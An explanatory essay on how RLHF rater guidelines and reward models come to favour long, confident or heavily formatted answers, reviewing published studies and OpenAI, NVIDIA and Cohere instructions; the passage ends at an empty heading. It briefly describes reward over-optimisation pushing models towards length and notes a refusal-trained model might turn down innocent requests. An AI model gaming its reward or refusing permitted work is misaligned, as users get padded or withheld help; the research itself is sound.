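# Rewriting rater guidelines to stop rewarding length, confidence and style

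## What is a rater guideline, and how does it affect a model?

A rater guideline is a company's written instructions for judging the answers of an AI assistant it is training. The people who judge the answers are called raters (also annotators, labelers or crowdworkers in research papers). Many work through a data vendor, such as Scale AI, which recruits and manages raters for AI companies. Raters usually read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The company then trains the assistant to produce more answers like the ones they chose.

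Raters have tended, out of habit, to favour answers that are long, assertive or well formatted, even when those answers are no more accurate, and training passes this preference on to the assistant. One remedy is to rewrite the guideline to put correctness first and penalise padding, meaning text that makes an answer longer without making it more useful. How much this helps depends on how training uses raters' choices and how closely raters follow the new guideline.

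### From a comparison to a reward

The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with preference data. Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that air molecules scatter blue light more than longer wavelengths, and the other trails off into "it's basically just physics". A rater picks the first. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together make one item of preference data.

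*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes what developers do with such items. When several raters have judged the same answers, developers combine their verdicts, perhaps by majority vote. They use the combined choices to build a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. Then they train the assistant to give answers that earn a high reward. Some newer methods train the assistant directly on the same human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

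The number of people involved can be small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT, and collected rankings on some 33,000 training prompts. To save time, OpenAI showed each rater four to nine answers at once. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36, so a rater who sorted nine answers by length alone would add 36 comparisons in which the longer answer wins.

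To turn choices into scores, most developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the reward r_A and answer B the reward r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing, because the differences stay the same. During training, the developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log P(chosen ≻ rejected) over all the pairs. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature. The formula also leaves out the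 rater's reasons, so a choice made for length is treated exactly like one made for accuracy.

A reward model can learn to favor a long wrong answer over a short correct one even if no rater decided that length matters more than truth. Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, raters choose the longer one 70 times in 100. The rewards that best fit those choices score the longer answer higher by ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Suppose also that when two answers are equally long, the same raters choose the correct one over the incorrect one only 65 times in 100, because the errors are hard to spot. Correctness then raises the score by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. If the two effects simply add, a long wrong answer scores 0.23 higher than a short correct one, and the reward model gives it a 56% chance of being preferred.

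Length earns a reward only if raters tend to share a preference about it. If half the raters had liked long answers and the other half short ones, the choices would have split evenly and length would have earned nothing. Majority voting amplifies a shared preference. When three raters each choose the longer answer 70% of the time, independently of one another, the majority chooses it about 78% of the time, and its lead in reward grows from 0.85 to about 1.29. The last stage can amplify the preference further, because training pushes the assistant towards whatever scores higher, even beyond the proportion in which raters chose it. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model to limit this kind of over-optimisation.

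If a better guideline lowered the 70 to 55, then by the same arithmetic length would be worth only 0.20, and the short correct answer would win about 60% of its comparisons with the long wrong one.

### Ranking, rating and scoring on separate criteria

Raters can rank answers from best to worst, or rate each answer independently on a scale of, say, 1 to 5. They can also give an answer separate ratings for criteria such as correctness and clarity.

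In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert gives an example of a ranking in which "Paris" followed by a date and a mention of the Eiffel Tower ranks above the single word "Paris". Whether that ranking is sound depends on what the user wanted. If the extra facts were useless, the ranking would show length bias, which means favouring a longer answer beyond what its extra content is worth.

According to Lambert, nearly all developers train on comparisons between pairs of responses and keep ratings as background information. Raters may also indicate how much better one response is, for example on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no tie option because the number of points is even.

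Guidelines often combine the forms. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA for which raters first scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then compared the two answers on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, so they could not call a tie, though they could declare both answers invalid. The two kinds of judgment mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness scores and the strength of preference. But among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Those preferences may have reflected real differences too small for a five-point scale to capture, or they may have been a matter of taste. Raters' habits about length or formatting can most easily influence close calls like these.

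### What a guideline contains

A rater guideline starts with the criteria for judging answers. OpenAI asked the InstructGPT raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. NVIDIA wrote a more detailed guideline for a later dataset, which is printed in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It has five criteria and describes what every score from 1 to 5 means for each.

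Criteria can conflict, so a guideline also needs a priority order, which ranks them by importance. Without one, raters comparing a correct but clumsy answer with a fluent but mistaken one will invent different rules for choosing. The order can change with the purpose. Ouyang and colleagues had raters put helpfulness first while labelling training data, then truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The excerpt in their paper is from the evaluation instructions, so it doesn't show the order raters used when producing the preference data.

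A strength scale defines how much better one response must be to count as "slightly better" or "much better", and these labels can affect training. Meta's Llama 2 team required a larger gap in reward for pairs with a strong preference, but the Llama 3 team dropped the idea after seeing diminishing returns. One method that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried counted a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. Under that method, a rater who marks answers "much better" because they are long does more damage than one who marks them "slightly better" for the same reason.

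Worked examples show how to use the scale. The published HelpSteer2 guideline has one for each level of strength, each with a short justification of the kind a rater might write. The full version had more examples.

The remaining pages deal with edge cases. In the HelpSteer3 guideline, many of these are reasons to skip a task, such as a prompt that contains a real person's private details, requires an answer of more than 2,000 words, or depends on events after July 2024. Under the same guideline, raters could use a search engine to check facts, could not copy text from a chatbot, and had to justify each preference in a sentence or two.

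Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to settle, supply independent evidence about some fact, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. A long guideline with a fixed priority order makes sense only if raters have the first role, in which the designers can overrule a rater who departs from what they would have said. Anthropic's researchers took a looser approach in 2022. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", partly in the hope of more varied data.

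Rewriting a guideline to discourage padding clearly extends the company's own judgment, since the company has a view about length and wants raters to apply it. Correctness is harder to handle this way. A company can tell raters to put accuracy first, but it often doesn't know which of two answers is accurate and depends on the raters for evidence. The company can also tell them to look things up, but instructions can't give them the expertise to judge what they find.

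### How a laboratory and a vendor settle the instructions

Most public information about the commercial side comes from people who have bought such data. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book about RLHF, Lambert describes the process from a buyer's position. Once the contract is in place, the laboratory and vendor agree on intricate instructions for each task, including corner cases and priorities. Data then arrives in weekly batches, over six weeks in Lambert's example of a smaller contract of about $500,000.

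The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks working out what data they want and how to collect it, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. To improve collection, the vendor needs feedback on how well the data is working, but a lab that cannot put each batch straight into its training pipeline will be slow to provide it. The buyer also cannot easily pause to think, because vendors book their raters weeks ahead. This leaves only a few chances to correct the instructions before the most important batches.

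OpenAI revised its instructions in closer contact with the raters. Ouyang and colleagues answered questions in a shared chat room, rewrote passages that were confusing or inconsistent, and changed the text as they got clearer about what they wanted to measure. They chose raters partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own, with a soft cut-off at 75%.

A laboratory that revises its guideline between batches has ratings from before and after the change, which an outsider would want as evidence of its effect. Comparing them would still require care, because the prompts, the raters and the models that wrote the answers may also have changed.

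The vendor's training can affect how raters judge answers, in addition to the written guideline. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI managed the raters for general, scientific and coding tasks, and a firm called Translated managed those for tasks in languages other than English. Scale AI's raters mostly called one answer "better" than the other, while Translated's more often chose ratings near the middle of the scale. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the answers closer in quality.

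### What outsiders can see

Very little of this material is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it; the largest recent releases of such data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. The instructions that buyers and vendors agree on are normally not published. OpenAI published its full InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered the copy that is now online.

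Chalkidis read the public documentation for six model families from five companies and similarly found that developers rarely specify which objective should take priority when two conflict, and disclose little about how they select and train raters. OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onward add no information on either point. A company may have a priority order that its technical reports leave out, so the published guidelines are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample, with NVIDIA's heavily represented.

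The secrecy makes it easy to confuse changes in what raters are told, what they do, and what the trained model does. None of these changes guarantees the next. Raters may read a new rule about padding, mention it in their written reasons and still choose the longer answer. Even if their choices change, the model's behaviour may not, because it also depends on the reward model, the penalty on drift and the mix of prompts. A model can also become terser for reasons unrelated to raters, for instance because its developers corrected for length in the reward. A guideline should therefore be judged by whether raters' choices change when its text does, and the model's behaviour is poor evidence of that.

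InstructGPT shows how hard it can be to trace a model's fault to its cause. OpenAI's evaluation instructions counted overly long or rambling answers as unhelpful, yet Ouyang and colleagues report that the finished model could still give long, hedging answers to simple questions. The cause might be the earlier instructions for training data, raters who did not apply them, or the training that came afterwards. The published ratings and excerpts are too limited for anyone outside OpenAI to tell which.

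## What showed that raters rewarded length, confidence and formatting?

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT that November, it acknowledged that the model wrote too much and overused certain phrases. It attributed this to over-optimisation of the reward and to its raters, whom it called trainers, because they "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The company gave no figures and did not estimate how much each cause contributed. Some of the length was probably intended, since the same post describes InstructGPT, ChatGPT's sibling, as a model trained to give detailed responses.

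Over the next three years, researchers outside OpenAI put numbers on the problem. They worked mostly from public datasets and public votes.

### A reward for length alone

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tested how much of RLHF's benefit came from length. They trained small Llama models on three datasets. Only WebGPT contains raters' judgments, with about 19,600 comparisons of long answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs technical answers from an online forum and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both a good answer and a deliberately worse one.

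RLHF made answers longer on all three datasets. The average rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward remained within the bands, so nearly all of it came from longer answers. The share that remained was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers had been close to the length limit from the start.

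They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

Here L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly that length scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. A panel of simulated judges, built on OpenAI's models, compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before RLHF.

| Dataset | Win rate with a learned reward model | Win rate with the length formula |
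|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

The formula did about as well as the reward models, but the judges were AI systems, which Singhal and colleagues warn may favour length themselves. A further test suggests that training for length changed more than length, and that the extra text was not all padding. When the researchers took eight answers from the untrained model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens and those from the length-trained model averaged 118. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty on drift ruled out repetitive filler and pushed the model towards fuller descriptions.

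Raters in WebGPT had only a mild preference for length. They chose the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.23 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Yet when a reward model trained on those comparisons scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's training and found that it never learned to predict most of the comparisons confidently. When it was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, including when its prediction was wrong.

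Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation between length and reward. It also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, a correlation of 0.62 remained after balancing. If the same is true of rater data, a reward model might still favour longer answers even if a guideline made raters indifferent to length.

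### When a longer answer deserves to win

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, found that, in 14 commonly used preference datasets, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had GPT-4 write concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and scored them with ten public reward models. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. The average scores were 4.09 for detailed answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 1.16 for concise ones.

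Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to human labelling, which is hard to accept for all 14 of their datasets. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers in one dataset, and a reward model judged them in another. Two more are cleaned-up versions of the same original, and at least one pools data from several sources. The collection therefore does not represent 14 separate groups of raters who all favoured length.

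Even when people chose the answers, a correlation between length and preference does not prove bias. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs the longer answer contains a step the user needs and the shorter one omits, so raters always choose the longer answer. In the other 80 pairs length makes no difference, and the choices split evenly. The longer answer then wins 60 times, although no rater has rewarded length for its own sake. By the same arithmetic, WebGPT's 55.7% could result if the longer answer had useful extra content in only about 11 pairs in 100.

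Length bias can also exist without a correlation between length and raters' choices. If the longer answers in a dataset are mostly rambling, a fair rater should usually choose the shorter one, so an even split would be a sign of length bias.

Hu and colleagues similarly distinguish an answer's "information mass", which tends to grow with length, from its "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency. When they pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times in a row, the repeated version lost to the single copy more often than it won. When they compared genuine answers of different lengths with a fixed set averaging 364 words, the win rate rose from 21% at about 150 words to 71% at about 710, then fell to 67% at about 910. GPT-4 was the judge in these tests, so they illustrate the distinction but are weak evidence about people.

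### Expressions of doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues searched four public preference datasets, including WebGPT and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, for expressions of certainty such as "I'm certain" and hedges such as "I think" or "perhaps".

Raters leaned slightly against emphatic answers, though the researchers had expected them to favour these. Emphatic phrases appeared in 2.72% of chosen answers and 2.95% of rejected ones. Raters also marked answers down for expressing doubt. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, and raters chose a hedged answer 9% less often when it competed with a plain one and 8% less often when it competed with an emphatic one.

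A plain statement already sounds confident, which may explain why emphatic wording brought no benefit. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's reply. The participants were willing to rely on nearly 90% of replies that began plainly, and on about the same share of those that began emphatically. When the reply began with a hedge, they preferred to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Guideline writers who told raters only to distrust emphatic language would therefore miss most of the problem. They would also have to tell raters not to punish honest doubt, and to check plain statements as carefully as emphatic ones.

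The preference was small among raters and very large in a reward model trained on these datasets. The model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it would choose the plain opening over the hedged one more than 99% of the time. The exact size of the gap means little, because the model scored fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer after them. But the GPT-3 and Llama 2 models changed in the same direction, using more hedges than emphatic phrases before RLHF and more emphatic phrases than hedges after it.

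Hedging raises the same problem as length, because hedged answers can actually be worse. Zhou and colleagues also gave nine language models multiple-choice questions and asked them to signal their certainty. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. If the answers in the preference data followed the same pattern, a rater who cared only about accuracy would also have chosen hedged answers less often. Counting phrases in existing data cannot separate a dislike of hedging from a preference for accuracy. That requires an experiment that varies the wording and compares the ratings, as Tom Hosking and colleagues did for assertiveness.

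### Formatting in public votes

Most of the evidence on formatting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The voters get no guidelines, so their votes show what people tend to choose without instructions.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group that ran the site tried to separate style from substance. The site already ranked models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model a strength β. LMSYS added terms for style:

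$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\dots+\gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, either length or the number of lists, headers or bold passages. Each γ is the weight of that feature, estimated from the votes. LMSYS divided the difference in the answers' lengths by their combined length, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. It then put all features on a common scale.

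In LMSYS's analysis of votes, length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival would win about 56% of votes. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the voters' apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain them.

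After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The models that fell had owed part of their position to style or to something correlated with it, and LMSYS acknowledged that it could not separate the two using the votes. For example, working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better, and the adjustment removes credit for both.

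The models in that ranking are long out of date, but the method is still in use. The site, now called Arena, publishes its rankings for text, vision, search and documents both with and without the style adjustment. In 2025 the site, then called LMArena, extended the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and again cautioned that a positive tone might simply go with better answers. Scale AI corrects its own ranking for similar factors, including length, formatting and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

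More recent entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* suggest that such habits depend on the setting. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying the style adjustment by default to its search ranking, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary conversations that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a correction for each. A company that rewrites its guideline for one kind of task therefore cannot assume that raters have the same habits on another.

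Arena's votes also suggest that people favour length less strongly than the language model that judges the benchmark AlpacaEval. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a correction that estimates which answer this judge would have preferred if both had been equally long. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. If the voters had favoured length as strongly as the judge did, the correction should have moved the two rankings further apart.

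### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues avoided many of the problems of correlational evidence by creating pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery (agreeing too readily with the user) or vagueness.

To test length, they had GPT-4o lengthen one of its own answers without changing anything else. They then had it shorten the longer version, and compared the two rewrites. Both had been rewritten, so any quirks introduced by rewriting should appear in both. They did the same for the other features, with 100 pairs for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those for flattery expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were about research on language technology.

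Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For every feature except vagueness, the researchers recruited 300 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. All spoke fluent English and had passed the site's test for AI tasks. They chose an answer or declared a tie, wrote a short justification, and judged at most three pairs in each study. The researchers asked them to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers, but gave them no priority order and no rule about length. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise, so those judges knew what the study was testing.

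Four reward models, all trained on a public collection that includes NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, scored the same pairs. The table shows how often people and the reward models preferred the version with more of each feature.

| Feature | People | Reward models | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 77.3% |
| List structure | about the same as the models | 89.5% | 80.7% |
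| Flattery | about 50% | somewhat less than people | 74.1% |
| Vagueness | much less than the models | about 61% | 85.7% |

People preferred the shorter answer about two times in three, while the reward models scored the longer one higher. People also chose answers with jargon less often than the reward models did. People and reward models favored lists about equally. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but commercial language models acting as judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time.

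The figure for length is less certain than it looks. It represents 30 of the 89 pairs left after the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, though it is still clearly below half. The agreement score counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, so it cannot fall below 67%, and a score of 71.9% means that all three people agreed on only about one pair in six. Three people choosing at random between two responses would all agree one time in four, although the option of a tie made unanimity rarer here. Individual raters evidently differed a lot over padding, even if the majority leaned against it.

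The rewriting was also imperfect. Bharadwaj and colleagues print an example in which a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise is expanded to mention jogging, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. The longer version adds some information but is much harder to read, so people may have rejected it because it was clumsy. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing lists. This is probably a copying error, but it makes the result for lists harder to check.

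In a sample of 2,500 real preference pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. In the experiment, however, people preferred the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. One explanation is that technical language in ordinary answers often accompanies real expertise, which people reward. People favored lists in both the experiment and the training data, where an answer with a list won 65.5% of the time against one without.

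The experiment's results for length can be reconciled with Arena's votes in a similar way. Arena's longer answers often contain more useful material. In the experiment, the two versions had nearly the same content, so the padding was easy to see. Bharadwaj and colleagues themselves suggest that isolating a feature made it more noticeable. A rater comparing two quite different answers, perhaps late in a long shift, may not notice which paragraphs add nothing. So people's dislike of obvious padding doesn't show that raters resist padding in ordinary work.

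Some of the preference for length seems to come from the reward model rather than the raters, and developers can address that part without changing the guideline. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the reward models 1,000 extra training pairs in which the padded answer was marked as worse. The models then chose the longer version about 45% of the time instead of 60%, but they still disagreed with people on individual pairs almost as often as before.

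People prefer lists, so a company that wants fewer of them has to ask raters to act against their own taste. It needs a reason to ask this, since a list is often easier to read than a paragraph.

Raters' tolerance of factual errors is more serious than any of these preferences. *Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of crowdworkers and AI judges by Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji, found that answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. A very short answer may leave out something important, but a grammatical slip rarely matters as much as a false statement. Wu and Aji then replaced the single overall rating with separate ratings for several qualities, including accuracy. AI judges took factual errors into account much better, but the crowdworkers did not improve significantly.

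## How did laboratories and data vendors rewrite their instructions?

Most public information about such revisions comes from OpenAI, which published instructions for its raters in 2022 and has released several versions of a document describing how its models should behave since 2024. Only scattered texts are available from other developers and vendors. None of the writers in the cases below said they had measured a preference for long, confident or heavily formatted answers and changed the wording because of it.

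### InstructGPT's two priority orders

InstructGPT raters put helpfulness first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Even in the evaluations, they had to choose the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan application. Because of this exception, the reversal changed fewer verdicts than the ranking alone suggests. Suppose a user asks how to repot a houseplant, and one answer explains every step but recommends a slightly wrong month, while the other has no errors but omits half the steps. Raters would choose the full answer under the training order, and probably under the evaluation order too. If the question were about a course of medication, the exception would not apply, and raters following the evaluation order would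 choose the answer without errors.

For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. This lets raters' own taste decide the cases that the written criteria don't settle, so a rater who enjoys long answers could follow the instruction and still favor length.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were exploring ways to have the model sometimes put truthfulness and harmlessness first in training as well, mainly by teaching it to refuse. Because applications carry different levels of risk, they thought that what a model refuses should probably be adjustable. They also noted that a model that learned to refuse might turn down innocent requests. They did not present the reversal as a correction, and their reasoning did not involve length or confidence.

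The evaluation text lists avoiding "overly long or rambling answers" as one of six examples of helpful behaviour, alongside writing clearly and asking for clarification when an instruction is confusing. Because the rule is part of helpfulness, moving truthfulness above helpfulness also moves it above this rule. That seems right when a long accurate answer competes with a short one that contains a serious error. When both answers are accurate, the rule still counts, but raters had to decide for themselves how to weigh it against the other five examples. A long answer can easily seem to solve more of the user's problem.

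The published excerpt has no rule about confident wording or formatting, and it addresses hedging only once. In that example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and a reply that it's "not totally clear" counts as misleading because a truthful answer would correct the false premise. The example is sound, but it concerns evasion. The excerpt gives raters no example of an answer that deserves credit for admitting honest doubt.

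During the project, OpenAI changed both the raters' instructions and the form they filled in. Raters could label training prompts "ambiguous", while test prompts had a label for unclear intent. Without dates for these changes, nobody outside OpenAI can match a batch of comparisons to the wording its raters were given.

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT later in 2022, it blamed the model's wordiness partly on its trainers' preference for longer answers. Its instructions had already described long-winded answers as unhelpful, but raters apparently kept rewarding them, which suggests that the written instruction was not enough.

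But the sequence proves little without ChatGPT's guideline. The line about rambling comes from evaluation instructions, and the people who produced ChatGPT's preference data may have been a different group who never saw it. If their guideline asked for detailed answers, they were following it when they chose the longer one, and the guideline was at fault. If it put helpfulness first and warned against rambling, they either ignored the warning or judged that the longer answers were worth the extra reading. These possibilities call for different remedies, and OpenAI's brief remark about its trainers is consistent with all of them.

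### Looser instructions, and a filter against short answers

Others who adapted the InstructGPT text did not always keep the rule about length. Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, wrote a much shorter guideline, partly derived from OpenAI's. Raters moved a slider from 1 to 8 to show which of two answers was more helpful, and "helpful" meant "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Lambert omitted OpenAI's definitions of truthful and harmless, the priority order and the warning about rambling.

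Lambert added rules of his own. Raters had to check that answers were complete and did not break off in the middle of a word or sentence. They also had to watch for answers that promised to do a task without doing it, or that drifted into an invented conversation between a human and an AI. Raters who did not know the subject could do some light research or skip the task. He gave no reasons for the changes, but the new rules look like responses to common faults in chatbots of the time.

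Under instructions like these, a rater who likes long answers and chooses them is doing the job correctly, so the length bias comes from the guideline rather than from raters disobeying it. Anthropic's early approach had the same consequence because it mostly left crowdworkers to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. A company that wants varied personal judgments may accept this bias.

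One set of reviewer instructions discouraged very short answers, the opposite of a rule against padding. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cohere For AI, a research organisation, prepared data for a model covering 101 languages. Much of the data came from templates that turn existing datasets into instructions with answers. At least two reviewers inspected each template, and a third settled disagreements. Reviewers recommended removing a template if its answers were very short or empty, if it nearly duplicated another template, or if it contained grammatical or structural errors.

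The review removed 50.2% of the English templates and 35.9% of the multilingual ones. Its stated aims included better quality and longer output. Üstün and colleagues explained that public collections contain many academic datasets with short answers. The reviewers were choosing examples for a model to imitate rather than comparing two answers, so their instructions were not a preference guideline. They still used length as a rough sign of quality, which was reasonable because a model trained on one-word quiz answers would be poor at conversation. The same rule of thumb does harm later in training, when every answer is already several paragraphs long.

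Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta changed how it used the strength of raters' preferences in training, but that doesn't show whether it gave its raters new instructions.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

In May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says the company intended to use it as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on RLHF. The draft, which one website mirrors as OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec*, refers to "data labelers" instead of trainers. It also says that OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, though the company had based parts of it on earlier RLHF documentation.

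The draft is therefore probably the closest public successor to the InstructGPT instructions. But it mixes existing documentation with newer research and plans for future models, and a reader can't tell which sentences raters were already using.

The InstructGPT text had warned only against answers that were too long. The draft's default was for answers to be thorough but efficient, so a rater could mark an answer down for being too short as well as too long. In one of its examples, a user gets dizzy on standing up. The bad reply is only a diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension." The good reply explains that orthostatic hypotension is a typical cause, lists others, and recommends seeing a doctor if the symptoms are severe or frequent. The longer, less assertive reply is better here, and a rater who had learned only to prefer short answers would choose the wrong one.

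By February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec had a section called "Use appropriate style", which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as default guidance on formatting and delivery, separate from the sections on what the model may say.

The version that OpenAI (2025) released that October has quite detailed rules. Its passage on length gives thoroughness, laborious tasks and the value of finished code or a complete email as reasons for longer answers. Its reasons for shorter answers are that they avoid hitting output limits and leave out redundant text, which wastes users' time and the money of developers who pay by the token. The model should not repeat the user's request, apologise more than once or keep mentioning that it is an AI. It should use bold, italics and bullet points only where they help someone scan the answer.

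The sample answers are more useful than these general statements, because they separate padding from worthwhile length:

- Asked for the capital of France, the model should answer in one sentence. An answer that begins with France's location, history and cuisine before reaching Paris is a violation.
- Asked how many piano tuners work in Chicago, it should give an estimate and then the assumptions behind it. The estimate alone is a violation.
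- Asked to list every week between two dates about five months apart, it should write out the whole list. Offering only the number of weeks is a violation.

In each case, the test is whether the extra text answers the question or supports the answer. Judging by word count would be wrong in two of the three cases. OpenAI sorts such samples into compliant answers, answers with minor issues, and violations. That is close to what a rater would need, although the document is written for the model.

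### How the Spec ranks doubt

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also ranks answers by correctness and confidence. The order from best to worst is a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. If a user asks for a hash (a long code that a program computes from a piece of text), putting "If I remember correctly" before the correct code is a minor issue. Giving a wrong code is a violation even with "I believe" before it, and a worse violation without that hedge.

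This ranking gives honest doubt more credit than raters in the public datasets did, who tended to mark hedged answers down. It works well for raters who know which answer is right. They should rank a plainly stated correct answer first, a hedged correct answer second, and a plainly stated error below both. Raters who don't know have to judge how likely each answer is to be right, and the ranking alone isn't enough to decide when hedging deserves credit.

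To see why, give the five outcomes evenly spaced scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and let *p* be the probability that the answer is right. The expected scores are

$$\text{confident: } 2p-2(1-p)=4p-2 \qquad \text{hedged: } p-(1-p)=2p-1 \qquad \text{no answer: } 0$$

The confident answer has the highest expected score when *p*, the probability of being correct, is above 50%. Silence scores highest below that, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident error scores −5 instead, the confident answer's expected score is 7*p* − 5, which exceeds the hedged answer's only when *p* is above 80%. Hedging is then best between 50% and 80%. Both sets of scores fit OpenAI's ranking. A guideline that asks raters to reward stated uncertainty therefore also needs to specify how heavily to penalize a confident mistake, and the penalty should vary with the stakes. OpenAI asks the model to express more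 caution where an error could do serious harm, but gives no numbers.

The same version discourages "excessive hedging", with the phrase "there's no one-size-fits-all solution" as an example. A rater would have to separate such filler from doubt worth stating, and OpenAI's rule of thumb is to mention uncertainty when it would or should influence the user's behaviour. I think raters can apply this distinction because they can usually imagine the user's decision even without knowing the answer.

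### Does the Spec still guide raters?

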